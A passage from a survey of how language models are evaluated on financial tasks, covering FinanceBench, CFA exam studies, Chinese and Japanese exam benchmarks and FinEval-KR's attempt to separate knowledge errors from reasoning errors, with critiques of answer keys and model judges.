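| Passages retrieved from all the filings | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Passages retrieved from the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| The filing itself, shortened if necessary | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The pages containing the evidence | 85% | 15% | 0% |

On FinanceBench, the same model scored from 19% to 85% on the same questions, depending on how much of the search had already been done for it. A company that reads "85% on FinanceBench" therefore needs to know which test setup produced that score.

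An analyst can work around a model that says it could not find a figure, but a wrong figure may end up in a valuation. When they had to search all the filings, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, both answered 19% of the questions correctly, but Llama 2 gave wrong answers to 70%, compared with 13% for GPT-4 Turbo.

The questions are hard partly because the filings are long. The filings behind the 150 questions average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens, 170 times the average FinQA input, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026). Tesseract Academy counted a median of 1,270 different numbers per filing and 69 per page cited as evidence. Many of the wrong numbers are also plausible. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that people and models easily mistake a division's results for the whole company's, especially when the table appears in a section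 about that division. Another common mistake is mixing up fiscal and calendar years, which is covered in *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, the data vendor Daloopa's test of its own product.

Small choices in the set-up had large effects in 2023. When the prompt contained the whole filing, GPT-4 Turbo answered 78% of the questions correctly if the question came after the filing and 25% if it came before. Islam and colleagues suspected that the model lost track of a question followed by thousands of tokens.

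Later work uses the same small sample because Patronus AI, the company behind FinanceBench, offers only those 150 questions free and licenses the full set. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 79% has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, so its lead over Claude 2, at 76%, is weak evidence that it is the better model. The public questions could also be in the training data of any recent model. Researchers still use them, often to compare the software around a model. *Bad Genius* (2026), for instance, runs GPT-5.4 on FinanceBench with five different methods. Other benchmarks, such as *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), give an agent a longer assignment that includes the search.

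### Which financial skills the questions test

When the passage comes with the question, these benchmarks test whether a model can pick out the right figures, match a financial term to its formula, and calculate in the right units. FinanceBench also tests whether the model can find the relevant passage. Judgement plays a small part in these benchmarks. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted the 141 public FinanceBench questions it could use by what they require. Fifty-three ask for a single figure and 47 for a complex calculation. Only nine ask the model to calculate something and then say whether the result is healthy, and two ask what caused a change.

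In *SECQUE*, Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to an analyst's work with 565 expert-written questions, including comparisons between companies. They supplied the relevant passages and used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. GPT-4o's answers were fully correct on 69% of the questions. One question is how interest coverage, operating profit divided by interest expense, changed at the chip company NVIDIA between 2023 and 2024. It rose from 16.1 to 128.3. An analyst would also ask why, and would see from the same figures that operating profit grew almost eightfold while interest expense hardly changed. The ratio doesn't show whether such profits can last.

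A model can also reach a correct answer by a bad method, a problem that FinQA's program accuracy was meant to detect. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by separately scoring the answer and the data fields the model used.

All of these tests also treat the report as correct. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mostly Chinese financial documents with planted errors. In one example, the text claims growth of 10.9%, but the table shows 5.7%. A model that answered a FinQA-style question from the table would get full marks even if it missed the contradiction. GPT-4o, the best of the mostly older models tested, had an F1 of 0.48 overall and 0.38 on errors that required financial reasoning, compared with 0.64 and 0.58 for the human reviewers.

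The questions also don't test whether a model can choose what to calculate. Marlow's profit was lower than last year's but higher than investors expected, and any of the models in this section could probably calculate both percentages. But a benchmark question has to specify one of these comparisons, whereas most of a shareholder's analysis is working out which one matters.

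## Professional examinations

In many countries, people have to pass an examination before they may audit a company's accounts or advise clients on tax. Researchers can give the same examination to a language model, which saves much of the work of building a benchmark because experts have already written the questions and solutions, designed to separate candidates who know the subject from those who don't. A pass mark also seems to give the score a meaning. A bank manager would learn very little from an F1 of 0.88 on PhraseBank, but already looks for job applicants who have passed the accountancy examination.

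Examinations also test whether a candidate knows the rules from memory. FinQA and FinanceBench mostly don't, because the answers to their questions are in a company's report. In an examination, a candidate might need to know how soon a company must hold a shareholders' meeting after losing half its directors.

### Chinese question collections

The first version of FinEval, from August 2023, consisted of the 4,661 academic questions described earlier. Guo and colleagues published an expanded version in 2025, with 8,351 questions and new sections on industry practice, security and agent tasks. They tested 19 models on a fifth of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 72.9.

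That average combines accuracy on the academic and security questions with a measure of word overlap on the industry questions and a model judge's marks on the agent tasks, so it is not the share of questions the model got right. Many of the security questions are about computing rather than finance. For example, the correct answer to one is that sensitive user data should not be stored in an unencrypted database. Claude's accuracy on the academic questions, 73.9%, is a better guide to its knowledge of finance.

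Guo and colleagues also gave 260 questions from the academic and security sections to six people. Three finance experts averaged 85.9%, and three undergraduates who had never studied the subjects averaged 30.1%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Claude's score in this comparison is 76%. However, the people answered relatively easy questions, while the models' scores are identical to their scores on the larger test. The experts' lead over Claude may therefore be smaller than the reported gap of about 10 points.

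*CFinBench* (Nie, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 99,100 questions. Its four parts follow a career in Chinese finance, from university subjects through entry qualifications and job-specific examinations to financial law. Questions with one correct option count for 40% of the score, those with several count for another 40%, and true-or-false questions count for 20%. Guessing on the single-answer and true-or-false questions alone would therefore earn about 20 points out of 100.

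The best of the 50 models, Yi1.5-34B, scored 60.16. GPT-4 scored about 55, behind several models designed for Chinese. FinMA, the small model that beat GPT-4 on PhraseBank, scored 23, while Llama 2 7B, a general model of the same size, scored 28. FinMA's financial training was in English, which put it at a disadvantage here. Still, it clearly had little knowledge of Chinese finance, despite its skill at labelling sentences.

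Most of the questions in CFinBench came from mock examinations that anyone can read online, so Nie and colleagues shuffled the options and had GPT-4 reword the questions to reduce the effect of contamination. In one example, a company's articles require nine directors, but on 25 April 2015 it has only five. The original answer, option A, was that the company should call a shareholders' meeting before 25 June. In the new version, the answer is option D, that it should call one within two months of 25 April.

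A model that had memorised "A" would now get the question wrong, while one that had learned the two-month rule from the original would still get it right. Learning the rule this way is hardly cheating, since human candidates also learn rules from practice questions. Contamination is a bigger problem in calculations, where a model that remembers the result may answer correctly without being able to work it out.

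### The CFA examinations

The longest record of results comes from the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) examinations, which lead to a widely recognised qualification for investment professionals. Level I has 180 separate questions with three options each. Level II has 88 questions in groups of four, and each group is based on a case description that often includes tables. Level III combines multiple-choice questions about cases with questions that require written answers, which are usually called essays, though many are short.

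The CFA Institute does not release past papers, so all the studies described here used mock papers, either from the institute or from AnalystPrep, a preparation company. The largest set, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took from official mock examinations, has 1,560 multiple-choice questions. The pass marks are also estimates. The usual rule for Level I is at least 60% in every topic and 70% overall, and for Level II at least 50% and 60%. For Level III, researchers usually average the scores on the two parts and require about 63%, a figure from a website for candidates.

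Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023), in *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the first two levels of the CFA exam. When asked only for an answer, ChatGPT failed both levels, with 59% on Level I and 47% on Level II. GPT-4 scored 73% and 57%. Telling GPT-4 to work step by step raised its Level II score to 61.4%, with at least 50% in every topic, which changed a fail to a narrow pass. Callanan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing both levels with suitable prompting, though a later study lists their Level II result as a fail.

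Callanan and colleagues suggested several reasons why Level II was harder for the models. Its prompts were about ten times as long as those for Level I and contained far more tables, and the case descriptions mixed the relevant facts with other details. When GPT-4 answered without step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy in ethics fell from 80% on Level I to 44% on Level II. They thought this might be because the Level II questions go deeper and depend more on the details of a situation.

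A year later, Mahfouz, Callanan and colleagues (2024), in *The State of the Art of Large Language Models*, tested 14 models on all three levels. The leading commercial models passed Levels I and II, but none passed Level III. GPT-4o came closest, with 63% on the multiple-choice questions and 46% on the essays.

Mahfouz and colleagues also ran an open-book test, in which a search program gave two Llama 3 models passages from the CFA textbooks. With the single passage that AnalystPrep had linked to each question, the larger model's score rose from 68% to 78% on Level I, but only from 58% to 61% on Level II and from 50% to 52% on the Level III multiple-choice questions. The smaller model gained 12 points on Level I but scored lower on the other two levels. A textbook helps most when the question is close to the text. Applying a rule to a long case takes more than knowing the rule, and an ordinary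 examination score does not separate these two abilities.

By July 2025, models were passing Level III as well. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest overall score, 79.1%. The leading models mostly scored between 71% and 77% on multiple choice, but their essay scores varied much more.

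These totals slightly overstate the models' performance. For each part of the exam, Shetty and colleagues counted a model's best result across several ways of prompting it, whereas a human candidate submits one set of answers. This matters little for o4-mini, which scored far above the pass mark, but more for Palmyra-Fin, a specialist financial model that scored 63.4%. Shetty and colleagues give the pass mark as 63% in some places and 65% in others, and Palmyra-Fin passes only by the lower figure.

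Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, published the most complete test in December 2025. They used 980 questions: 540 from three Level I papers, 176 from two Level II papers and 264 from three Level III papers. The first two sets came from the CFA Institute's practice packs and the third from AnalystPrep. All six of the recent reasoning models they tested, which can work through a problem at length before answering, passed all three levels. The best results in each study were:

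| Study | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callanan and colleagues | 74.6% (GPT-4) | 61.4% (GPT-4) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mahfouz and colleagues | 88.1% (GPT-4o) | 77.8% (Claude 3 Opus) | 65.8% (Claude 3 Opus) | 46.2% (GPT-4o) |
| Shetty and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | 76.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.2% (o4-mini) |
| Patel and colleagues | 97.6% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 94.3% (GPT-5) | 86.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 92.0% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |

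The abstract by Patel and colleagues assigns the 97.6% to Level II, but their results table and conclusion give it as the Level I score. The rows are not strictly comparable because the exam papers changed. About 42% of the Level I questions in the 2023 study required a calculation, compared with 22% in the 2025 study. The change probably helped the models, but it can't explain most of the rise, because GPT-4 scored at most 81% on Level I and 70% on Level II when Patel and colleagues tested it on the new exam papers.

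### The questions that strong models still get wrong

When a model gets 97% of the questions right, the few remaining errors may reflect the answer key as much as the model. One of GPT-5's Level I errors concerns the Modigliani–Miller theorem. In its simplest form, without taxes, the theorem holds that a company's value does not depend on how it divides its financing between debt and shares. Suppose the shareholders of a company without debt expect a return of 10%. If the company replaces half of its share capital with debt at 6%, the shares become riskier and their holders expect 14%. The average cost of financing stays the same:

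$$0.5 \times 6\% + 0.5 \times 14\% = 10\%$$

The question requires choosing the most accurate of three statements about the theorem. GPT-5 chose the statement that the higher cost of equity exactly offsets the greater use of cheaper debt. The answer in the key is that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases. Both statements are true in this example, and the official explanation itself includes the point that the overall cost of capital does not change. GPT-5 made only 18 errors on the 540 Level I questions, so a few disputable keys would account for a good part of them.

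Patel and colleagues found that ethics had the highest relative error rate among the strongest models on the first two levels. On Level II, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models missed 17% to 21% of the ethics questions, compared with 7% or 8% of all questions. In one case, an analyst and his supervisor develop an investment-selection model for their own use. Their employer reviews it and says it does not meet the firm's needs. They then sell it to an outside fund manager and tell the employer about the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the rules because they had not obtained written consent first. According to the answer key, neither had, since they had kept the firm informed and offered it the model first.

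An overall score can hide a weakness in one topic. Grok 4 scored 86% on Level II but missed 11 of the 24 ethics questions. With two more errors in ethics, it would have scored below 50% in that topic and failed the level.

On the multiple-choice part of Level III, the worst topic was performance measurement, which covers how to judge a fund manager's results. GPT-5 missed 9 of the 12 questions, as did the much older ChatGPT. Random guessing would miss 8 on average. Twelve questions are too few to tell whether models have a real gap in their knowledge or some of the questions or answer keys are odd.

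### Marking the essays

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the Level III essays need a judge. Patel and colleagues used o4-mini and gave it the case, a reference answer, the marking scheme and the model's answer. They warn that model judges tend to give higher scores to long answers that sound thorough. Gemini 3.0 Pro's essay score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. That gain may come partly from better answers and partly from longer ones.

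Shetty and colleagues compared a model's grading with a person's. GPT-4.1 and a certified CFA grader both marked all 989 essay answers from the 23 models. They gave the same mark about 70% of the time, but the human grader's marks were 5.6 points higher on average, perhaps partly because GPT-4.1 had been instructed to be strict. GPT-4.1's marks put o4-mini first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth, while the human grader's put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and o4-mini third.

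GPT-4o's results show how much a pass can depend on such details. Mahfouz and colleagues reported 46% for its essays, which GPT-4o marked itself and a CFA charterholder then checked. In the study by Shetty and colleagues, the model judge gave it 61% and the human grader gave it 64%. Patel and colleagues reported 67%. The studies used different essays and prompts, and possibly different versions of GPT-4o, so we cannot tell how much of the 21-point range comes from the marking. The most recent models score well above 63%, so their passes depend less on these details. But the 92% comes from a single model judge, and Patel and colleagues say their essay scores are approximate and need checking by human experts.

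### Examinations newer than the models

All of these results are open to the objection that the models may have seen the questions before. FinEval and CFinBench draw heavily on public mock examinations. The CFA mock papers are behind paywalls, but former candidates discuss questions online, and Patel and colleagues could not rule out that paraphrased versions were in the training data.

Some evidence suggests that memorisation did not have a large effect on the scores. Callanan and colleagues tested their 2023 exam papers for memorisation and found no sign of it. Patel and colleagues later gave a June 2023 version of GPT-4 the CFA Institute's practice packs for 2024 and 2025. When it had to answer without showing its reasoning, it scored 73.3% on Level I and 55.7% on Level II, almost the same as the 73.2% and 57.4% that Callanan and colleagues had found. If memorisation had produced much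 of the earlier scores, the scores on the newer papers should have been lower, unless those papers were easier or reused old questions.

A better approach is to use examinations that did not exist when the developers trained the model. In November 2026, *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) did this with 321 questions from six Japanese examinations held between May and August of that year. The examinations cover public accountancy, tax, financial planning, bank counter services and two kinds of bookkeeping. About 60% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short answer, a completed form or an essay. A coding agent wrote the programs that converted the official documents into test questions, and one of the researchers checked every question. The checking took about two hours per examination, so adding next year's examinations should take little work.

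The overall score is the average of the six examinations. Without tools, the results for three of the 12 models were:

| Model | Overall | Lowest score outside tax | Tax accountant examination | Overall with web access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8% | 97.1% | 79.4% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 96.0% | 73.7% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 84.2% | 48.1% | 92.9% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The tax examination was hard for every model. It consists entirely of essays and long calculations across 11 subjects, and essay marks depend on how many points from a reference answer the response covers. One common error was stating the purpose of a legal provision correctly but failing to list its requirements.

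All six examinations took place after all reported training cutoffs, but only three of the 12 models had a reported cutoff. These three included the two leaders, Claude Fable 5 (January 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (end of April 2026). Developers choose how to define these dates and may continue training on newer material afterwards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, before the tax examination in August, which is some independent evidence that the model had not trained on that examination.

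The results therefore make contamination a poor explanation for the high scores of the best models in late 2026. They don't rule it out for every earlier result, since the models and examinations were different. New examinations also resemble old ones, and a model may have been trained on many years of past questions with their solutions. But human candidates prepare in the same way, and a model that can use past questions to answer new ones has learned something useful.

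A model can score lower on a new examination because the law has changed, even if memorised answers did not raise its scores on older ones. One accountancy question in JFinBench depends on rules that Japan amended in March 2026, after Claude Fable 5's cutoff. Without tools, the model relied on the old rules and failed all three attempts. With web access, it looked up the current law and answered correctly every time.

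Missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure overall, while purely arithmetic errors were rare. A language model assigned the causes, and a researcher who independently labelled 30 of the failures agreed with it on 26. Consistent with this diagnosis, every model improved with web access, and the weaker ones usually gained most. GLM 5.3 Flash, for example, rose from 57.7% to 87.6%. The models most often consulted the Japanese government's database of laws. The instructions prohibited looking for published answers, and Sugiura and colleagues gave zero to the eight attempts, out of 11,556 in the main set, in which an answer had appeared in the search results.

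With web access, the best commercial model's lead over the best open-weight model shrank from about 12 points to 4, but the ranking changed little. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that a model with more prior knowledge is better at selecting what to look up and applying it. For a firm whose software includes a search tool, the score with web access is more relevant, and it makes the open-weight model a more serious candidate.

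### What a pass mark means for a model

Examinations test breadth of knowledge well because their questions cover the whole syllabus. A model that answers 97% of 540 Level I questions correctly almost certainly knows most of the standard concepts in investment analysis, which no number of questions about company reports could show. The evidence is weaker for any single topic, such as performance measurement, which has only 12 questions. It is also limited to the syllabus, so a high CFA score is little evidence that a model knows Japanese inheritance tax.

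A human pass mark is harder to apply to a model. Mahfouz and colleagues note that, besides passing the examinations, candidates for the CFA charter need a bachelor's degree and three years of relevant work experience, and that they prepare for more than a thousand hours on average. An employer who sees the charter on a CV can therefore assume many things that the examinations never tested, such as that the applicant has dealt with colleagues and worked with incomplete information. The employer cannot infer these things from a model's passing score.

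Even within the examination, a model's abilities can be uneven in a way that would be very strange in a person. In the 2024 study, Claude 3 Opus had the highest score on Level II and on the multiple-choice part of Level III, but received 6.8% for its essays. The newest models no longer have such a large gap between the two parts of Level III, but the example shows why a model's success on one kind of question is weaker evidence of its ability on other kinds than a person's success would be.

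A model's errors also have different consequences from a person's. An analyst who passes with 75% may misunderstand some rules, but a colleague will probably misunderstand different ones and can catch some of the mistakes. If a bank gives the same model to 500 employees, one error about a tax rule can reach all of their clients. In the JFinBench example, the model's use of the old accounting rules was a systematic error, and a second attempt without access to the new rules didn't correct it.

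Sugiura and colleagues warn that a high score on their test is not a professional qualification and does not show that a model can replace a licensed accountant. Only tests of professional work can show whether examination scores predict the quality of that work.

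## Separating knowledge from reasoning

Suppose that Marlow Pumps borrows €100,000 at 6% a year and repays it over ten years in equal monthly instalments of about €1,110. A model that treats 6% as the monthly rate will calculate an instalment of about €6,000. It may not know that the interest rate has to match the payment period, or it may know this rule and have failed to use it. An accuracy score counts both cases as the same error, but a textbook or a search tool can help a model that lacks the rule and may do little for one that misapplies it.

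FinEval-KR tries to measure failures of knowledge and failures of reasoning separately. It gives the model a second attempt with the missing knowledge supplied.

### The experiment with 200 problems

Dou and colleagues first tested whether supplying knowledge affects accuracy. They gave GPT-4o 200 financial calculations, and it solved 64.5% of them from the problem alone. The score rose to 80.5% when the prompt also gave the values of the variables, and to 92.5% with the formula.

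They conclude that knowledge is a necessary condition for correct reasoning. The 24 additional problems solved with the formula support this, but the variables produced a larger gain of 32 problems. Finding the right values in a problem takes some financial knowledge, but much of the task is careful reading.

A list of variables can also give away how the examiner wants the problem solved. In the example that accompanies the experiment, a quantity grows from 50,000 in early 2022 to 67,000 on 7 April 2025, and the model has to find the annual growth rate. The answer key counts this as three years:

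$$\left(\frac{67{,}000}{50{,}000}\right)^{1/3} - 1 \approx 10.2\%$$

The period from 1 January 2022 to 7 April 2025 is about 3.26 years, which gives 9.4%. This is the better answer to the question as written, although counting whole years is a common shortcut. The second version of the prompt specifies $n = 3$. A model that had measured the period exactly would switch to 10.2% and gain a mark, even though its knowledge of finance had not changed.

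### Two attempts at each question

The full dataset has 9,782 questions in Chinese, covering 22 subfields. A language model generated them from nine standard textbooks on subjects from corporate finance to monetary policy. The prompt specified that each question should require a single calculation that an undergraduate could do in at most three steps. OpenAI's o1 then checked the questions and solutions and labelled the knowledge points each question requires.

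In one question, a British company has a Canadian subsidiary whose earnings rise from C$10 million to C$12 million while the Canadian dollar falls from £0.58 to £0.52. The earnings grow by 20% in Canadian dollars but only 7.6% in pounds, from £5.8 million to £6.24 million. The knowledge points for this question include currency translation and the accounting standard that governs it.

The test then runs as follows:

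1. The model answers the question in its own words, step by step.
2. A model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the answer with the reference solution. If the final result is wrong, the judge finds the first wrong step, explains the error and writes down the knowledge that was missing.
3. The model tries the question again, with the missing knowledge in the prompt and an instruction to apply it correctly.
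4. The judge reviews the second answer and compares the two attempts.

The judge attributes the original error to missing knowledge if the second answer is right, or if it is still wrong but the first mistake comes at a later step. If the model goes wrong at the same step again, the judge attributes the error to reasoning. The rule doesn't cover a second attempt whose first mistake comes at an earlier step.

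When the first answer is right, the judge accepts the whole solution, even if a step was faulty. The argument is that the questions are new and take several steps, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

### The knowledge and reasoning scores

Let $N$ be the number of questions, $C$ the number of right answers and $K$ the number of errors that the judge attributes to missing knowledge. Accuracy and the reasoning score are:

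$$\text{Acc} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad RS = \frac{C}{N-K}$$

The reasoning score leaves out the questions that the model failed for lack of knowledge. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, with 18 knowledge errors and 12 reasoning errors, its accuracy is 0.70 and its reasoning score is 70/82, or about 0.85.

The knowledge score counts knowledge points instead of questions:

$$KS = 1 - \frac{\text{distinct points involved in the knowledge errors}}{\text{distinct points in the whole test}}$$

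The number of errors is therefore not enough to calculate the score. If the 100 questions involve 150 distinct points and the 18 knowledge errors involve 24 of them, the score is 1 − 24/150, or 0.84. If all 18 errors involve the same four points, it is 0.97, although the model still fails 18 questions. The score can also be too low, because one failure counts a point as missing even if the model used it correctly in other questions.

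A more useful figure follows from the first two formulas. Dividing accuracy by the reasoning score gives $(N-K)/N$, so

$$1 - \frac{\text{Acc}}{RS} = \frac{K}{N}$$

This is the share of all questions that the model failed for lack of knowledge. In the example it is 1 − 0.70/0.854, or 18%. The same calculation on the published averages of repeated runs gives the last two columns here:

| Model | Accuracy | Knowledge score | Reasoning score | Failed: knowledge | Failed: reasoning |
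|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.3% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 28.8% | 42.9% |
| Fin-R1-7B | 41.5% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 25.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 8.8% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.0% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 5.2% | 7.3% |

Fin-R1-7B is a small specialist financial model. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

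### Whether knowledge still limits the models

From these results, Dou and colleagues conclude that "knowledge coverage is no longer the performance bottleneck" for mainstream models. They note that the best models have similar knowledge scores and that reasoning scores closely follow accuracy. But models with similar knowledge scores can still miss many questions for lack of knowledge, as the example with four points shows. The link between reasoning scores and accuracy follows partly from how they are calculated, since both have the number of right answers in the numerator.

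Their own error attributions suggest otherwise. GPT-4o failed about 15% of all questions for lack of knowledge, nearly half of its errors. Across the 18 models with repeated runs, the share of errors attributed to lack of knowledge ranges from 40% to 55%. DeepSeek-R1's rate of knowledge errors was 8 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, and its rate of reasoning errors was 10 points lower, so both contributed to the gap between the two models. Either knowledge still matters a good deal, or the rule attributes too many errors to a lack of it.

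Analyses of the models' mistakes give some support to the first possibility. Tang and colleagues traced about a third of DeepSeek-R1's failures on their hardest problems to wrong formulas and another fifth to misunderstanding the problem. They put the misunderstandings down to a lack of financial knowledge. Missing knowledge was also the main cause of failure in the Japanese examinations of 2026.

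*XFinBench* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025) found that supplying knowledge often helped very little. Its 4,235 questions come from three graduate-level textbooks, and human annotators linked each question to the most relevant finance terms. When the prompt included the definitions of those terms, only Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models tested, improved consistently. GPT-4o did slightly worse on questions about future trends, and most of its remaining calculation errors had little to do with the supplied knowledge.

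The form of the help may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues supplied general definitions chosen before the model answered, whereas the judge in FinEval-KR writes its hint in response to the model's mistake. In a published example, a model used an annual rate of 6% to calculate monthly loan payments, and the "missing knowledge" was that such payments require the monthly rate, not the annual one. This hint corrects the model's answer as much as it supplies textbook knowledge.

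Tang and colleagues found a similar difference when they gave models either passages from financial encyclopedia articles or short Python functions based on those articles. On the hardest problems, the passages slightly lowered the scores of both models tested. The functions raised GPT-4o's score from 83.2% to 91.6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 83.2% to 87.0%.

However, the functions sometimes contained most of the solution. The library includes one that calculates an investor's net return from a hedge fund after both fees, as in the problem described earlier, so a model that receives it only has to fill in five numbers. GPT-4o's gain shows that it can use a ready-made method, but doesn't show that it lacked knowledge of hedge-fund fees.

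My reading of these results has to stop short of a single answer, because tests differ in the knowledge they require.

A textbook formula probably appears many times in every large model's training data, but a rule that Japan changed in March 2026 may not appear at all.

### Bloom's taxonomy and the "apply" score

FinEval-KR also divides reasoning errors by level, using Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies what learners do with their knowledge and comes from education research. It uses five of the taxonomy's six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse and evaluate. It omits "create" because every question has a fixed answer. In the currency example, converting the earnings into pounds is "apply", and working out the effect of the exchange rate is "analyse".

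The score for a level $j$ starts from the reasoning score and subtracts a penalty for the reasoning errors $R_j$ at that level:

$$CS_j = RS \times \left(1 - \alpha \frac{R_j}{N-K}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for the lower levels. Models score lowest on "apply", and Dou and colleagues infer that even the best models have trouble applying knowledge.

The published numbers don't fit the formula. GPT-4o has a reasoning score of 0.807, so reasoning errors account for at most 0.193 of the questions in the denominator. Even if all of those errors were at the "apply" level and $\alpha$ were 1, the formula would give an "apply" score of 0.807 × 0.807, or 0.65. The published score is 0.59. The formula also doesn't adjust for the number of steps at each level. If most steps in a set of calculations are "apply" steps, most errors will occur there even when a model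 is equally good at every level. The low "apply" scores are therefore poor evidence of a special weakness at that level.

### What a successful second attempt proves

The attribution rule rests on a finding from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which studies what models do when a supplied document conflicts with what they already know. Dou and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that a model is more likely to follow the document when it is less confident in its own answer, and they infer that a model that follows the hint must have had weak knowledge of the point.

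That inference is too strong, because a tendency across many questions doesn't show what a model knew in a particular case, and models also follow wrong documents when they know the correct answer. *How Faithful are RAG Models?*, an online summary of the study, reports that models did this more than 60% of the time when the document was wrong but plausible.

A model might also succeed the second time for other reasons. The hint may help it recall a rule it had already learned or locate a slip. Or it may succeed by chance, since models often give different answers to the same question. FinEval-KR has no control condition in which the model tries again without a hint. The accuracy of most models hardly changes from run to run, but this doesn't rule out chance, because a model can get 70% right each time while failing on partly different questions.

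The growth problem is a hard case for the rule because the error is in the answer key, and the rule has no category for that. A model that answers 9.4% disagrees with the key, so the judge has to find a mistake and name the missing knowledge, perhaps that the period is three years. If the model then answers 10.2% after this hint, the rule classifies the mistake as a lack of knowledge, and if it still answers 9.4%, as a failure of reasoning.

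An error that persists after the hint is also uncertain evidence of faulty reasoning. The model may lack a second piece of knowledge that the judge didn't identify, or the hint may have been too vague to help. A repeated error at the same step is still reasonable evidence that the supplied fact wasn't enough.

### Models as authors, solvers and judges

Because language models wrote the questions, checked the solutions and judged the answers, the results depend heavily on the human checks. Thirty postgraduates in finance, economics or statistics checked a random tenth of the dataset. Two of them independently checked each question, solving it before they saw the reference solution. Three senior experts then rechecked a tenth of that sample. The dataset's reported accuracy is above 90%.

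That is good enough to distinguish GPT-4o from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not to explain the best models' remaining errors. DeepSeek-R1 was marked wrong on 13% of the questions. If, say, 6% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for nearly half of those apparent failures. The growth problem suggests that some wrong reference answers look plausible, so a quick check may miss them.

Experts also reviewed the judge's work and found that it located the first wrong step in 92% of cases, identified 94% of the missing knowledge and attributed 93% of errors correctly. When o1 was instead given the whole task in a single direct prompt, it attributed only 20% correctly, so breaking the task into smaller steps seems to have helped a great deal.

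An attribution error of 7% would have only a modest effect on the results. GPT-4o failed about 31% of the questions, so even if every wrong attribution went in the same direction, the share of questions it failed for lack of knowledge (15%) would change by only about two percentage points. The attribution rule itself is a larger source of uncertainty, because an expert can confirm that the second answer was right but cannot tell from this whether the model already knew the formula.

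The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is also weaker than many of the models it judges. In a single run, it answered 64% of the questions correctly. A reference solution makes judging easier, but only if the solution is correct. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a small judge with better reference answers agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did with model-written references. Better references might therefore improve FinEval-KR more than the stronger judge its developers plan to use.

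*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) describes a model judge in finance as "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth" and recommends calibrating its scores against human ratings. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, compared its judge with blinded human ratings. In FinEval-KR, by contrast, the experts reviewed the models' outputs, and a reviewer who has just read a plausible diagnosis may be inclined to accept it.

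The published accuracy of Doubao-pro-32k is also inconsistent, at 42% in the table of single runs and 78% in the table of repeated runs. The repeated scores differ from one another by only a fraction of a point, so chance can't explain the gap. A change of model version or settings might, but no explanation is given, so readers can't tell which figure to trust.

### Asking for the fact directly

A more direct way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask for that fact by itself. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) did this ten times for each fact and counted the fact as known if no wrong answer was more common than the correct one. In the loan example, the question would be which monthly rate corresponds to 6% a year. If the model answers 0.5% in eight of ten attempts and still uses 6% for Marlow's instalments, it has probably failed to apply a rule it knows.

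*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares the steps of a model's reasoning with a large collection of small facts and looks for knowledge that is missing or misapplied. This doesn't require a second attempt, but it again depends on a model to do the checking.

Even a direct question cannot always separate knowledge from reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe an error in which o1 valued an American option, which its holder may exercise at any time before it expires, without taking early exercise into account. The model could very probably have defined an American option correctly if asked, and would then have passed a direct test of that knowledge. But a finance teacher might reasonably say that a student who forgets early exercise when valuing the option has not fully learned what an American option is.

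## Risk assessment and price prediction

In the tests described so far, the writers could determine the right answers when they wrote the questions. A bank considering a loan to Marlow Pumps must judge whether the company will repay before anyone can know. Several benchmarks test this kind of judgement using past cases with known outcomes.

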